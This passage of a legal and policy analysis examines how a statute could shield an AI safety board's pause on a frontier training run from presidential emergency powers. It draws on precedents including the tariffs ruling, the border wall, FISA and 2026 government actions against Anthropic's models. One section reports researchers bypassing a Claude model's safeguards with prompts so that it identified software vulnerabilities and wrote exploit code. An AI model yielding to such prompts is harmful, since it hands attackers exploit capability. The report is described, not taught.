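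The board's drafters should copy the 2008 rule and leave out any phrase like "except as authorized by statute", which would invite government lawyers to search the U.S. Code for a suitable statute. But the rule would not have helped the plaintiffs prove that the agency had listened to them, and it did not waive the government's immunity. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to surveillance under the 2008 act itself, 5–4, because the challengers could only speculate that the government would intercept their messages.

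The 2008 act also protected telephone companies from lawsuits for helping the programme. If a president secretly ordered Calder to resume its run, Calder's lawyers would know of that precedent. No clause in the board's statute can stop a later Congress from granting immunity to a company that broke a pause.

### How the border wall survived a spending limit

In early 2019, after a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion of the $5.7 billion he had requested for barriers on the Mexican border. On 15 February he signed the spending law and declared a national emergency.

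President Trump relied partly on 10 U.S.C. 2808 to fund border barriers. In an emergency that requires the armed forces, this section lets the Defense Secretary carry out military construction "without regard to any other provision of law". The construction must be necessary to support the troops, and the money must come from funds Congress has already provided for military construction. The administration argued that troops were already helping at the border and that barriers would make their work easier. It redirected $3.6 billion from other military projects.

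El Paso County, Texas, and a local human rights group sued. In October 2019, in *El Paso County v. Trump*, Judge David Briones ruled for them. He relied on a condition attached to the 2019 spending law that barred officials from increasing funding for an item in the president's budget request unless Congress approved the increase or had provided a way to transfer the money. Briones held that this specific limit prevailed over the general construction power, and in December he blocked the use of the $3.6 billion.

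A month later the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, let the spending go ahead while it considered the case. In December 2020 it reversed Briones because the county lacked standing. The county had argued that it would suffer because the government had taken $20 million from a project at Fort Bliss, a nearby army base. The court thought the effect on the county's economy and tax revenue was too indirect. It did not decide whether the rider had made the spending unlawful.

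Other challengers did little better. Several states and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, persuaded the Ninth Circuit that section 2808 did not authorize the wall projects. But that ruling came in October 2020, 20 months after the declaration and less than four months before President Biden ended the emergency. In July 2019 the Supreme Court had already let the government spend $2.5 billion from a separate military account, because it found that the challengers probably had no right to sue over the condition on that money. Even the House of Representatives, whose spending power was at stake, had to litigate for more than a year over whether it could sue.

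Spending limits are hard to enforce in court because they protect the public, and few people can show that a breach injured them personally. This weakens one of the better ideas for a government-run AGI project, a ban on spending on work that the board has paused. The ban would restrain budget officials who wanted to obey the law, but if officials ignored it, there might be nobody with standing to sue.

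### What the tariff ruling decided

The plaintiffs in the tariff case were well placed to sue because the government was billing them. Seven small businesses and 12 states challenged two sets of tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. One set applied to Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs, and the other to almost every country over trade deficits. The president argued that the power to "regulate" imports includes the power to tax them.

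On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected the government's argument that the power to "regulate" in IEEPA includes a power to impose tariffs. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do to foreign transactions, and none of them mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not identify any other law in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. Its reading would also have let a president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids.

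In another part of his opinion, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, Chief Justice Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, which expects Congress to be clear when it hands over a power of vast economic or political significance. The three saw no reason to exempt emergency laws. Justice Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough without the doctrine.

*Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the rejection of an emergency exception a "holding" that challengers can use in other cases. Challengers can cite it, but it does not bind lower courts because only three justices supported it. The better authority is the 2023 decision against President Biden's student-loan forgiveness, in which a majority rejected a similar argument about an emergency law.

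The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) describes the tariff holding as narrow but significant. It is even narrower for the board, because the Court relied on a power missing from IEEPA's list, and the list does include the power to compel, which is the one a president would use on Calder. The government also conceded that presidents have no constitutional power of their own to impose tariffs in peacetime, whereas in a dispute over AGI the president would almost certainly claim power as commander in chief. The ruling is good evidence that judges will read an emergency law closely even when the president insists that the country's future depends on it, but it doesn't replace an exclusion clause.

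By then, the tariffs on Chinese goods had been in effect for just over a year, and the worldwide tariffs for more than ten months. The Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases, had found both sets unlawful in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them for almost nine months after that first ruling. The Supreme Court decided the case 15 weeks after hearing arguments, which is quick by its own standards.

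Arnold & Porter estimated that importers had paid $170 billion, while *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026) put the figure at more than $200 billion. The Court did not address refunds. Justice Kavanaugh warned in dissent that repayment might be difficult, but money can at least be returned. If Calder finished its model during nine months of appeals, the board could win the case too late to stop it.

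After the ruling, the president ended the IEEPA tariffs and proclaimed new ones under the Trade Act of 1974. The section he used allows a maximum rate of 15 per cent for up to 150 days. The Congressional Research Service notes that his own lawyers had earlier told the appeals court that the section had no obvious application to trade deficits. The decision still restrained him somewhat, by moving him from a law with no limits on tariffs to one with a cap and a deadline.

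Two of the small businesses in the case had sued in the federal district court in Washington and won, but the Supreme Court ordered that court to dismiss their suit because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. If nobody else had sued in the right court, the tariffs would have lasted longer. A board statute should therefore name one court for these disputes.

### Why judges avoid the declaration itself

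No court in these disputes decided that the president had declared an emergency without good reason. Judges usually treat that issue as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to elected officials or that the law gives judges no standard for answering. Both descriptions apply under the NEA, which does not define an emergency and gives Congress the job of ending one.

Challengers also face a procedural obstacle, because people normally challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover the president. In the TikTok cases the judges reviewed the Commerce Department's list of banned transactions and left the president's order alone.

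Under the usual approach, as Beetlestone described it, courts let politicians decide whether to declare an emergency but can still check whether the actions taken under the declaration fit the power Congress delegated. This approach goes back to a 1982 appeals court decision. In the tariff case, the government told the U.S. Supreme Court that the declaration was unreviewable. The Court noted the claim but did not rule on it, since it could decide the case on the meaning of "regulate".

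IEEPA allows a president to use its powers only to "deal with" the declared threat. The Court of International Trade accepted that drug trafficking was an emergency but found that the drug tariffs failed this test because they merely put pressure on foreign governments. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so challengers can still make this argument, but the question remains unsettled.

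Diamond argues that judges should take a "harder look" when a declaration alone triggers a power. He wants them to hold hearings on the evidence and allow wider access to government documents, especially if officials have misled courts before. He points out that a judge blocked the use of National Guard troops in Oregon after finding the president's account "untethered to facts", and that five courts blocked attempts to halt offshore wind projects despite national security claims.

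This approach would help the board less than it helped Oregon. A judge can learn about conditions in Portland from police records and local witnesses. To assess whether a rival state is months away from AGI, a judge would have to rely on secret intelligence and on forecasts that experts dispute. Few judges would reject a president's claim of danger on that evidence, and those who did might be wrong.

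That is another reason for the board's clause to apply whether or not the emergency is real. An express prohibition also helps if the president bypasses the agencies and gives the order personally. Judges can still stop the officials who carry out such an order, but the Supreme Court stressed in a 2025 nuclear-waste case that lawsuits to stop them rarely succeed and must show that a specific statutory prohibition was violated.

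### What decided the four disputes

| Dispute | What the law provided | Who sued | Was the action public? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok restrictions | An exclusion covering indirect regulation | The company and users who would lose income | Yes, with start dates announced | It never took effect |
| Warrantless wiretapping | An exclusivity clause, beside an exception for anything a statute authorized | People who mostly could not prove they were targets | No, for four years | More than five years |
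| Border wall | A general spending limit against a broad construction power | A county, advocacy groups, states and the House | Yes | Nearly two years, until a new president ended it |
| Tariffs | No mention of tariffs | Importers who had to pay, and states | Yes | Just over a year |

Clear wording helped, but the challengers who won also had an obvious injury from a public order. Those who lost had to guess at a secret programme or trace their injury through a chain of budget effects. These four disputes are a small sample, and they are famous partly because the president's claims were unusually bold. In ordinary sanctions cases under IEEPA, judges review the government's decisions but mostly uphold them.

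The board's position is poor by this measure, since Calder may welcome the order. A member of the public who fears a catastrophe would probably lack standing, because courts would call the harm speculative. A competitor might have a better chance if the board had paused its run too. It could argue that it was losing business while Calder went ahead, and courts often accept that kind of economic injury. Relying on a rival's commercial interest to protect the public is odd, but the statute could give such companies an express right to sue.

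The board is the natural plaintiff, but it would need explicit authority to sue and to use its own lawyers. The Justice Department normally represents federal bodies in court, so the board would otherwise have to ask the president's lawyers to sue the president's officials. Judges might also object that the case was a dispute within the executive branch. The best precedent is from 1974, when the Supreme Court let a special prosecutor subpoena President Nixon's tapes, partly because a regulation expressly allowed him to contest the president's claims of secrecy. A statute would be a firmer basis than a regulation. The statute should also expressly waive sovereign immunity if anyone, including the board, is to recover money from the government.

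The statute needs a separate rule for secret orders, because a president could classify the order to Calder and forbid the company to mention it. The statute could provide that an order to resume work has no legal effect until the board receives a copy, and require the developer to report the order within hours. Board members with security clearances could read a classified order, and a judge could hear the case in private. An official might still hide the order, but Calder's managers would know that it gave them no legal protection.

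The hardest problem is that a court may not rule until after an emergency order has taken effect. The TikTok challengers won in time because the Commerce Department had given nine days' notice of the app-store ban, but an order to Calder could take effect at once. In the tariff case, the lower courts suspended their own rulings during the appeals, which left the president's policy in force. A board statute should instead keep the pause in force until a court has ruled and any appeal is over.

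Congress has written automatic rules of this kind before. In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld one that suspended court orders on prison conditions while judges reconsidered them. The president would object that litigation could then delay the response to a real attack. Short deadlines for the courts would partly address that objection, and the rule could exempt requests to use existing models.

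## Do notices to Congress and expiry dates work?

Because a court may rule too late to stop a training run, drafters also look to Congress. Some emergency laws require the president to notify Congress of his actions. Others end his authority on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Notices have rarely led Congress to stop a president. Expiry dates have sometimes worked better, but only where the president could not extend them alone.

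### What Congress lost in 1983

The NEA originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but never send to the president. The Supreme Court ruled out such devices, known as legislative vetoes, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country after he overstayed his student visa, and the House alone had voted to reverse their decision. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

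Congress then rewrote the NEA to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

The War Powers Resolution still lets Congress direct the president to end hostilities by concurrent resolution, and Congress did so over Iran in June 2026. The House passed the resolution 215–208 and the Senate agreed, 50–48. A White House official said the vote had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). An oversight statute that let Congress protect the board by concurrent resolution would get the same result.

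### How Congress has voted on emergencies

Goitein calculates that Congress should have held more than 90 rounds of the six-monthly reviews that the NEA requires by 2024. Yet before 2019 members had introduced only one resolution to end an emergency, and the president revoked that declaration before they could vote. The executive branch also apparently stopped sending most of the required spending reports more than 20 years ago, except for emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone.

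Since 2019 members have forced more votes:

| Emergency | House vote to end it | Senate vote to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border wall, early 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Veto; the House voted 248–181 to override, 38 votes short |
| Border wall, autumn 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Veto; the Senate voted 53–36 to override, 7 votes short |
| COVID-19, 2023 | 229–197 | 68–23 | President Biden signed it |
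| Canada tariffs, April 2025 | None | 51–48 | Stopped in the House |
| Brazil tariffs, October 2025 | None | 52–48 | Stopped in the House |
| Canada tariffs, October 2025 | None | 50–46 | Stopped in the House |
| Canada tariffs, February 2026 | 219–211 | None | Went to a Senate committee |

Only one resolution to end a national emergency, the COVID-19 resolution, has become law. Biden opposed it, but he had already promised to end the emergency the following month, so Congress has still never ended an emergency that a president was determined to keep.

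The House vote of February 2026 fell 68 votes short of the majority needed to override a veto. Even a veto-proof majority may not hold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* describes two domestic bills from the month before that had passed by veto-proof margins. After President Trump vetoed them, enough House Republicans switched sides for the overrides to fail.

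### How the House stopped counting days

The House held no tariff votes in 2025 because its leaders had suspended the NEA's fast-track procedure. That procedure gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency and requires a floor vote within three days of the report. The procedure lets the minority force a vote that the majority's leaders want to avoid.

In March 2025 House Republicans added a sentence to the rule for debating a government funding bill. It said that for the rest of that year's session, no day would "constitute a calendar day" for resolutions to end the emergencies declared on 1 February, which supported the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The 15 days therefore never ran out. According to the National Taxpayers Union, the House did the same for the worldwide tariffs in April. In September it extended the block. Six Republicans initially opposed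 the September rule, enough to defeat it, but leaders held the vote open until three changed their minds, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Democrats have used similar tactics. Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025) reports that they twice waived the fast track in 2021 to protect the COVID-19 emergency, which also spared the House from voting on two resolutions the Senate had passed.

Either house can always switch off a fast-track procedure written into a statute, because the Constitution lets each house set the rules of its own proceedings. In the House, the procedure works as a House rule, so a simple majority can change it without the Senate or the president. The same would be true of a fast track in the board's statute.

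The block lasted only while the majority supported it. In February 2026 three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat another extension of it, and the vote on Canada took place the next day. By then the tariffs were a year old. The Supreme Court struck them down nine days later.

Drafters can turn this tactic to the board's advantage. A House rule can stop counting days for the House's own business, but under *Chadha* one house cannot extend a legal deadline that binds the president. If the statute ended permission to resume a paused run after 30 days unless Congress enacted an approval, House leaders who refused to hold a vote would end the permission instead of protecting it.

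### A notice that the president skipped

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. A president may remove one, but must tell both houses of Congress 30 days beforehand. In 2022 Congress also required the president to give "detailed and case-specific reasons".

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately, without notifying Congress. Eight of them sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. She reasoned that the president could notify Congress and dismiss them again 30 days later.

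The notice duty failed because the law set no useful consequence for breaking it. If a president restarted Calder's run without telling Congress, a ruling eight months later that he had broken the law would come too late to help. The board's statute should make an order invalid unless the president has notified Congress, as with the earlier rule for secret orders. Calder's lawyers would then have a reason to ask for proof of notice before anyone resumed work, because resuming under an invalid order would break the pause.

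The statute should also not let the president waive the notice. The DPA requires notice to Congress before the government makes loans or loan guarantees above $50 million in total, but it lets the president waive that duty during a declared national emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would remove the waiver.

### When notice has helped

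The best evidence for notifying Congress comes from 2019. In August an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The Director of National Intelligence normally passes such complaints to the intelligence committees in Congress, but the acting director held this one back. On 9 September Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, told the committees that it existed. Two days later the White House released about $390 million in military aid it had been withholding from Ukraine. The House opened an impeachment inquiry later that month.

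Atkinson's notice was not the only cause. Senators from both parties had been pressing for the aid, and the White House already knew about the complaint. But the committees might not have learned of it so soon if they had depended on the president's appointee. The following April, the president gave Congress the required 30 days' notice that he was removing Atkinson, but put him on leave immediately, so Atkinson could not keep working during that time.

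The war with Iran is a smaller example. Inspectors general must review overseas operations that last more than 60 days, and in June 2026 they began reviewing this one. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reports that officials still maintained that hostilities had ended. The review went ahead anyway because it did not require the president to agree that there was a war.

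In July the president formally notified Congress that military action had restarted, and on the 23rd the House voted again to direct him to end the war. This is weaker evidence that notice works, since members would have known about the fighting without a letter. Notice would matter more for an order to resume a training run, which could easily stay secret.

The FRONTIER Act's three-day notice would come from the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. A board statute should give the board and the developer separate duties to notify Congress, so that one could still do so if the other were ordered to keep quiet.

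### Expiry dates on emergency orders

An expiry date can apply to an emergency order, to the power used to issue it, or to the statute that created the board. An expiry date on the order helps the board most, provided the president cannot extend the order alone.

Under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), the president can extend a national emergency by issuing a notice each year. Goitein found that emergencies had lasted almost a decade on average, and that 31 had lasted longer than that. Diamond notes that President Trump extended his energy emergency for another year in January 2026 without further explanation.

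The War Powers Resolution has a stricter limit. A president who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. But when the deadline for the Iran war arrived on 1 May 2026, President Trump told Congress that it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated" (PBS News, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). His administration said they had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April. After the ceasefire collapsed in July, senators from both parties asked whether the administration was evading the law by starting a new 60-day count (IANS, *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny*, 2026).

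A president could get around a 30-day limit on work at Calder the same way, by suspending the order on day 29 and issuing a new one a week later. The statute should therefore count the total days of work on a model under all emergency orders, whether or not the days are consecutive.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a much shorter limit. Senior officials could halt dangerous AI work immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit.

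The 72-hour limit would also suit an order to restart work, because three days is too short to finish most large training runs. But the rule for the waiting period should be reversed, so that work stops after 72 hours and resumes only if the court agrees. Otherwise, the government could keep the run going just by filing a request.

### Expiry dates on emergency powers

Most of the DPA has had an expiry date since 1950. When Congress first renewed it in 1953, it kept three of the act's seven main parts and let the other four expire. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, presidents lost the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. This is the best evidence that an expiry date can end a power permanently.

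Renewal has since become routine, with at least 53 so far. But the DPA lapsed at the start of October 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. A defence act passed in December extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law signed that September included another extension, probably to 11 December like the others in the package.

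The 2025 lapse stopped agencies from issuing new priority contracts, but existing ones continued. Agencies could arguably even place new orders under some of them, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. If the government had signed a priority contract for Calder's model the day before the lapse, Calder would still have had to honour it. Congress can also renew a lapsed law retroactively, as it did with the DPA in 1991 after a gap of about ten months.

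*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists four sections of the DPA that the sunset does not cover. One is the liability protection that Calder could invoke if it broke a pause.

There was a more dramatic failure to renew in surveillance law. Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also search that material for information about Americans, and members of both parties want the agencies to get a warrant first.

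Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House rejected a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, so Congress extended the law by ten days, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026) reported. Congress later added 45 more. Negotiators were moving towards a three-year deal when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while Pulte remained Trump's choice, and it lapsed on 12 June.

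Section 702 was still lapsed in early December, but the agencies were still using it. The law lets collection continue until the FISA court's year-long approval of the programme expires, and the court had given that approval in March. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day.

The expiry date gave Congress some bargaining power over section 702. Members got a debate about warrants, and they could refuse to renew the section when they distrusted the person who would oversee it. But they may lose that advantage if Congress revives section 702 through the annual defence bill, which few members want to vote against over one provision. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some senior Democrats want to do this before the new Congress meets, although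 the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the section.

Both renewals suggest that the board's statute should end any permission to resume work when the power that authorized it ends, with no exception for existing contracts or approvals.

### An expiry date on the board itself

ARI's blueprint would end the whole federal scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A reasonable argument for this is that AI changes quickly, and nobody can be confident that rules written in 2026 will make sense in 2035. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) similarly argues that section 702's approaching expiry gives Congress an opportunity to examine how agencies use it.

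But an expiry date on a protective statute would let Congress abolish the board by doing nothing. To renew the statute, supporters would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president's signature. If the president vetoed the renewal, 34 senators could end the board by blocking an override. A president who resented a pause could wait for the statute to expire or demand weaker powers for the board in exchange for signing.

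Congress has let an independent watchdog expire before. After Watergate it created a procedure for appointing independent counsels, prosecutors who investigated senior officials and whom the president could not freely dismiss. The law had to be renewed every five years. It lapsed in 1992, Congress revived it in 1994, and it expired for good in 1999. By then many members of both parties thought the prosecutors had too much power and too little supervision, so the expiry date arguably worked as intended. A board that had made enemies in both parties could also be allowed to lapse, whether or not it had done its work well.

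Drafters can get most of the benefit without the risk by putting expiry dates only on the parts most likely to become outdated. ARI's blueprint already has the regulator review the computing threshold on a fixed schedule. A statute could also end the president's emergency override procedure after nine years unless Congress renewed it, while keeping the board and its pauses in place.

### Who needs the votes

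The choice between a rule that ends an order unless Congress approves it and one that keeps it going unless Congress objects matters more than the number of days allowed. With every member voting, the two rules compare like this:

| Rule | Votes needed to keep the order | Votes needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| The order lasts unless Congress objects, and the president vetoes the objection | 146 representatives or 34 senators | 290 representatives and 67 senators |
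| The order lapses unless Congress approves | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |

The vice president can break a tie in the Senate, so 50 senators may be enough to approve an order. The figures for approval also depend on a fast track, because without one, 41 senators could block a vote and end an order that most of Congress supported.

The Senate's April 2025 vote against the Canada emergency, 51–48, had no legal effect. If the emergency had needed approval and senators had voted the same way, the Senate alone could have ended it, whatever the House did with its calendar. (The ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day limit would not have applied, because that emergency rested on IEEPA alone.)

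Members might vote differently if the outcome depended on them. A senator who can safely oppose a tariff when a veto is certain may hesitate if the vote would actually end an emergency that the president calls essential to national security. An expected veto can also discourage opposition. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, one House Republican who disliked the tariffs voted to keep the emergency because a veto would have made the vote merely "a political thing".

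An approval rule would therefore protect the board best when the opposition controls at least one house. A president whose party holds both could often get the 218 House votes and 51 Senate votes. Only six House Republicans voted against the president in the tariff vote he lost. Still, a president seeking approval would have to persuade almost all of his party to support the restart publicly, which is harder than persuading a third of one house to sustain a veto.

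## Other laws a president could use against AI developers

Expiry dates on emergency orders do not limit orders issued under ordinary laws. In 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, the Pentagon blacklisted it, and the Energy Department ordered an oil company to restart a pipeline that state regulators had kept shut. None of these actions required a declared emergency. Drafters who protect the board by listing laws have to guess which ones a future president will use.

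### How a letter took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

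At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models. The requirement took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

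David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic called the problem minor. In its own tests, several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same vulnerabilities.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which also exempted the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to search for security weaknesses itself, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute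 to standards for later models.

A president could use the same kind of bargain against a board. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) listed the risk of another shutdown among the possible obstacles. If a developer wanted to respect the board's pause, the government could restrict its existing products and offer to lift the restriction once the paused run resumed. A clause that forbids only orders would not cover this bargain, because nobody would have ordered the company to resume.

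### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which officials use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. They had used these notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

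According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two grounds. One was a section of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4817) that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an export regulation (15 C.F.R. 744.22) on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

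The regulation was poorly suited to a ban on all foreign nationals, including Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter also did not identify the military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic problem is that export controls apply only to exports. When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests most members thought existing law did not cover it.

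The government still has a reasonable argument. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include some tools for cyberattacks, so Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology. But that would justify a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use, unless Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest.

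Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, leaving a court little reason to settle the question. Legion's case would have been difficult anyway, because ECRA exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

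According to the Harvard essay, IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the letter, partly because of its exclusion for informational materials, which had defeated the TikTok restrictions. That exclusion could not directly help Anthropic's customers because the government had used a different law.

### What Congress asked

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. ECRA requires an interagency process and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology for control, and the members asked whether the department had followed those steps. They also asked what evidence supported the finding, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could resume.

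According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but in his view they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

Kessler also told members that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. He was referring to companies that ignored a voluntary scheme, created by executive order on 2 June, under which developers show new models to the government before release. A company that has watched a competitor lose its two best products overnight may feel it has to take part.

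ECRA does not require a declared emergency, so the NEA's rules on publication and yearly renewal did not apply. Bloomberg first made the text of the letter public on 16 June.

### Would the FRONTIER Act have covered the letter?

Jay Obernolte, one of the four members who wrote to Lutnick, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Its exclusivity clause would bar officials from limiting a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the act's procedure. The June letter limited deployment, and it also limited internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

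On its face, the letter would have fallen outside the clause because of the grounds it stated. Officials can find that a technology is essential to national security, or that a foreign intelligence service might obtain it, without finding that a catastrophe is imminent.

Anthropic could have argued that those grounds concealed the government's real concern, catastrophic risk. The clause also covers actions based "in substantial part" on such risk, and Sacks had spoken publicly of a cyber weapon. But the bill sets a minimum level of harm, and his description gave no figure for the harm. Anthropic would also have had to argue that the government feared a catastrophe while itself insisting that there was little to fear. The two claims are consistent, but a judge would have had to examine officials' motives beyond what the letter stated, which judges are reluctant to do when national security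 is involved.

A version of the clause that applied regardless of the government's reasons would easily have covered the letter. It would also have prevented the Commerce Department from blocking the sale of a model's weights to a hostile army, unless Congress made an exception for ordinary export controls. A board's clause that banned lifting a safety pause, whatever the government's reasons, would disrupt much less because few ordinary laws depend on the power to lift one.

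### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday in February 2026 to agree, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

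The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the DPA to make it remove its limits. He called these threats contradictory because one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats its model as essential.

Hegseth chose to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with the company. However, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

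The Pentagon issued two designations under separate statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. A federal judge in California blocked the section 3252 designation in March. In August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work. Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and was considering further review.

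The two designations are good evidence against relying on a list. They came from a single dispute, and after Anthropic defeated one, the Pentagon could still enforce the other. The legal blog Notice & Comment describes section 4713 as rarely used, so a drafter could easily have left it off the list.

A designation cannot lift a board's pause, but officials could use one to punish a company for obeying the pause. If Calder had promised the Pentagon a model and then stopped work on the board's orders, officials could call it an unreliable supplier. The California ruling might not help Calder, because it protected Anthropic's speech, and obeying a regulator is not obviously speech. The board's statute should therefore forbid officials from penalizing a company for complying with a pause, whether by ending a contract, refusing a licence or designating the company a risk.

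### An order to restart a pipeline

The closest precedent for an order to Calder comes from the oil industry. Sable Offshore, a Houston company, wanted to resume sending oil through a California pipeline that had been out of use since a 2015 spill, but state regulators were blocking it. In December 2025 Sable asked the Energy Department to use the DPA to order it to operate the pipeline, because it believed a federal order would override state law.

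On 3 March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel agreed with Sable's legal theory in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026), accepting the company's account of the facts without verifying it. Ten days later the Energy Department ordered Sable to resume pumping immediately (Dodge and Tucker, 2026). California sued. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the order cited the energy emergency, although the DPA powers it used do not require one.

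Sable wanted the order, and Calder probably would too. The government and a willing company can arrange an order together, and the regulator then has to take both to court.

The opinion's main argument would not work against a federal board. It relies on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, and a pause under an act of Congress is federal law too. But the office also concluded that a DPA order can displace penalties for breaking a court-approved settlement, even if the settlement is based on federal claims. Government lawyers would probably make a similar argument about penalties for breaking a pause.

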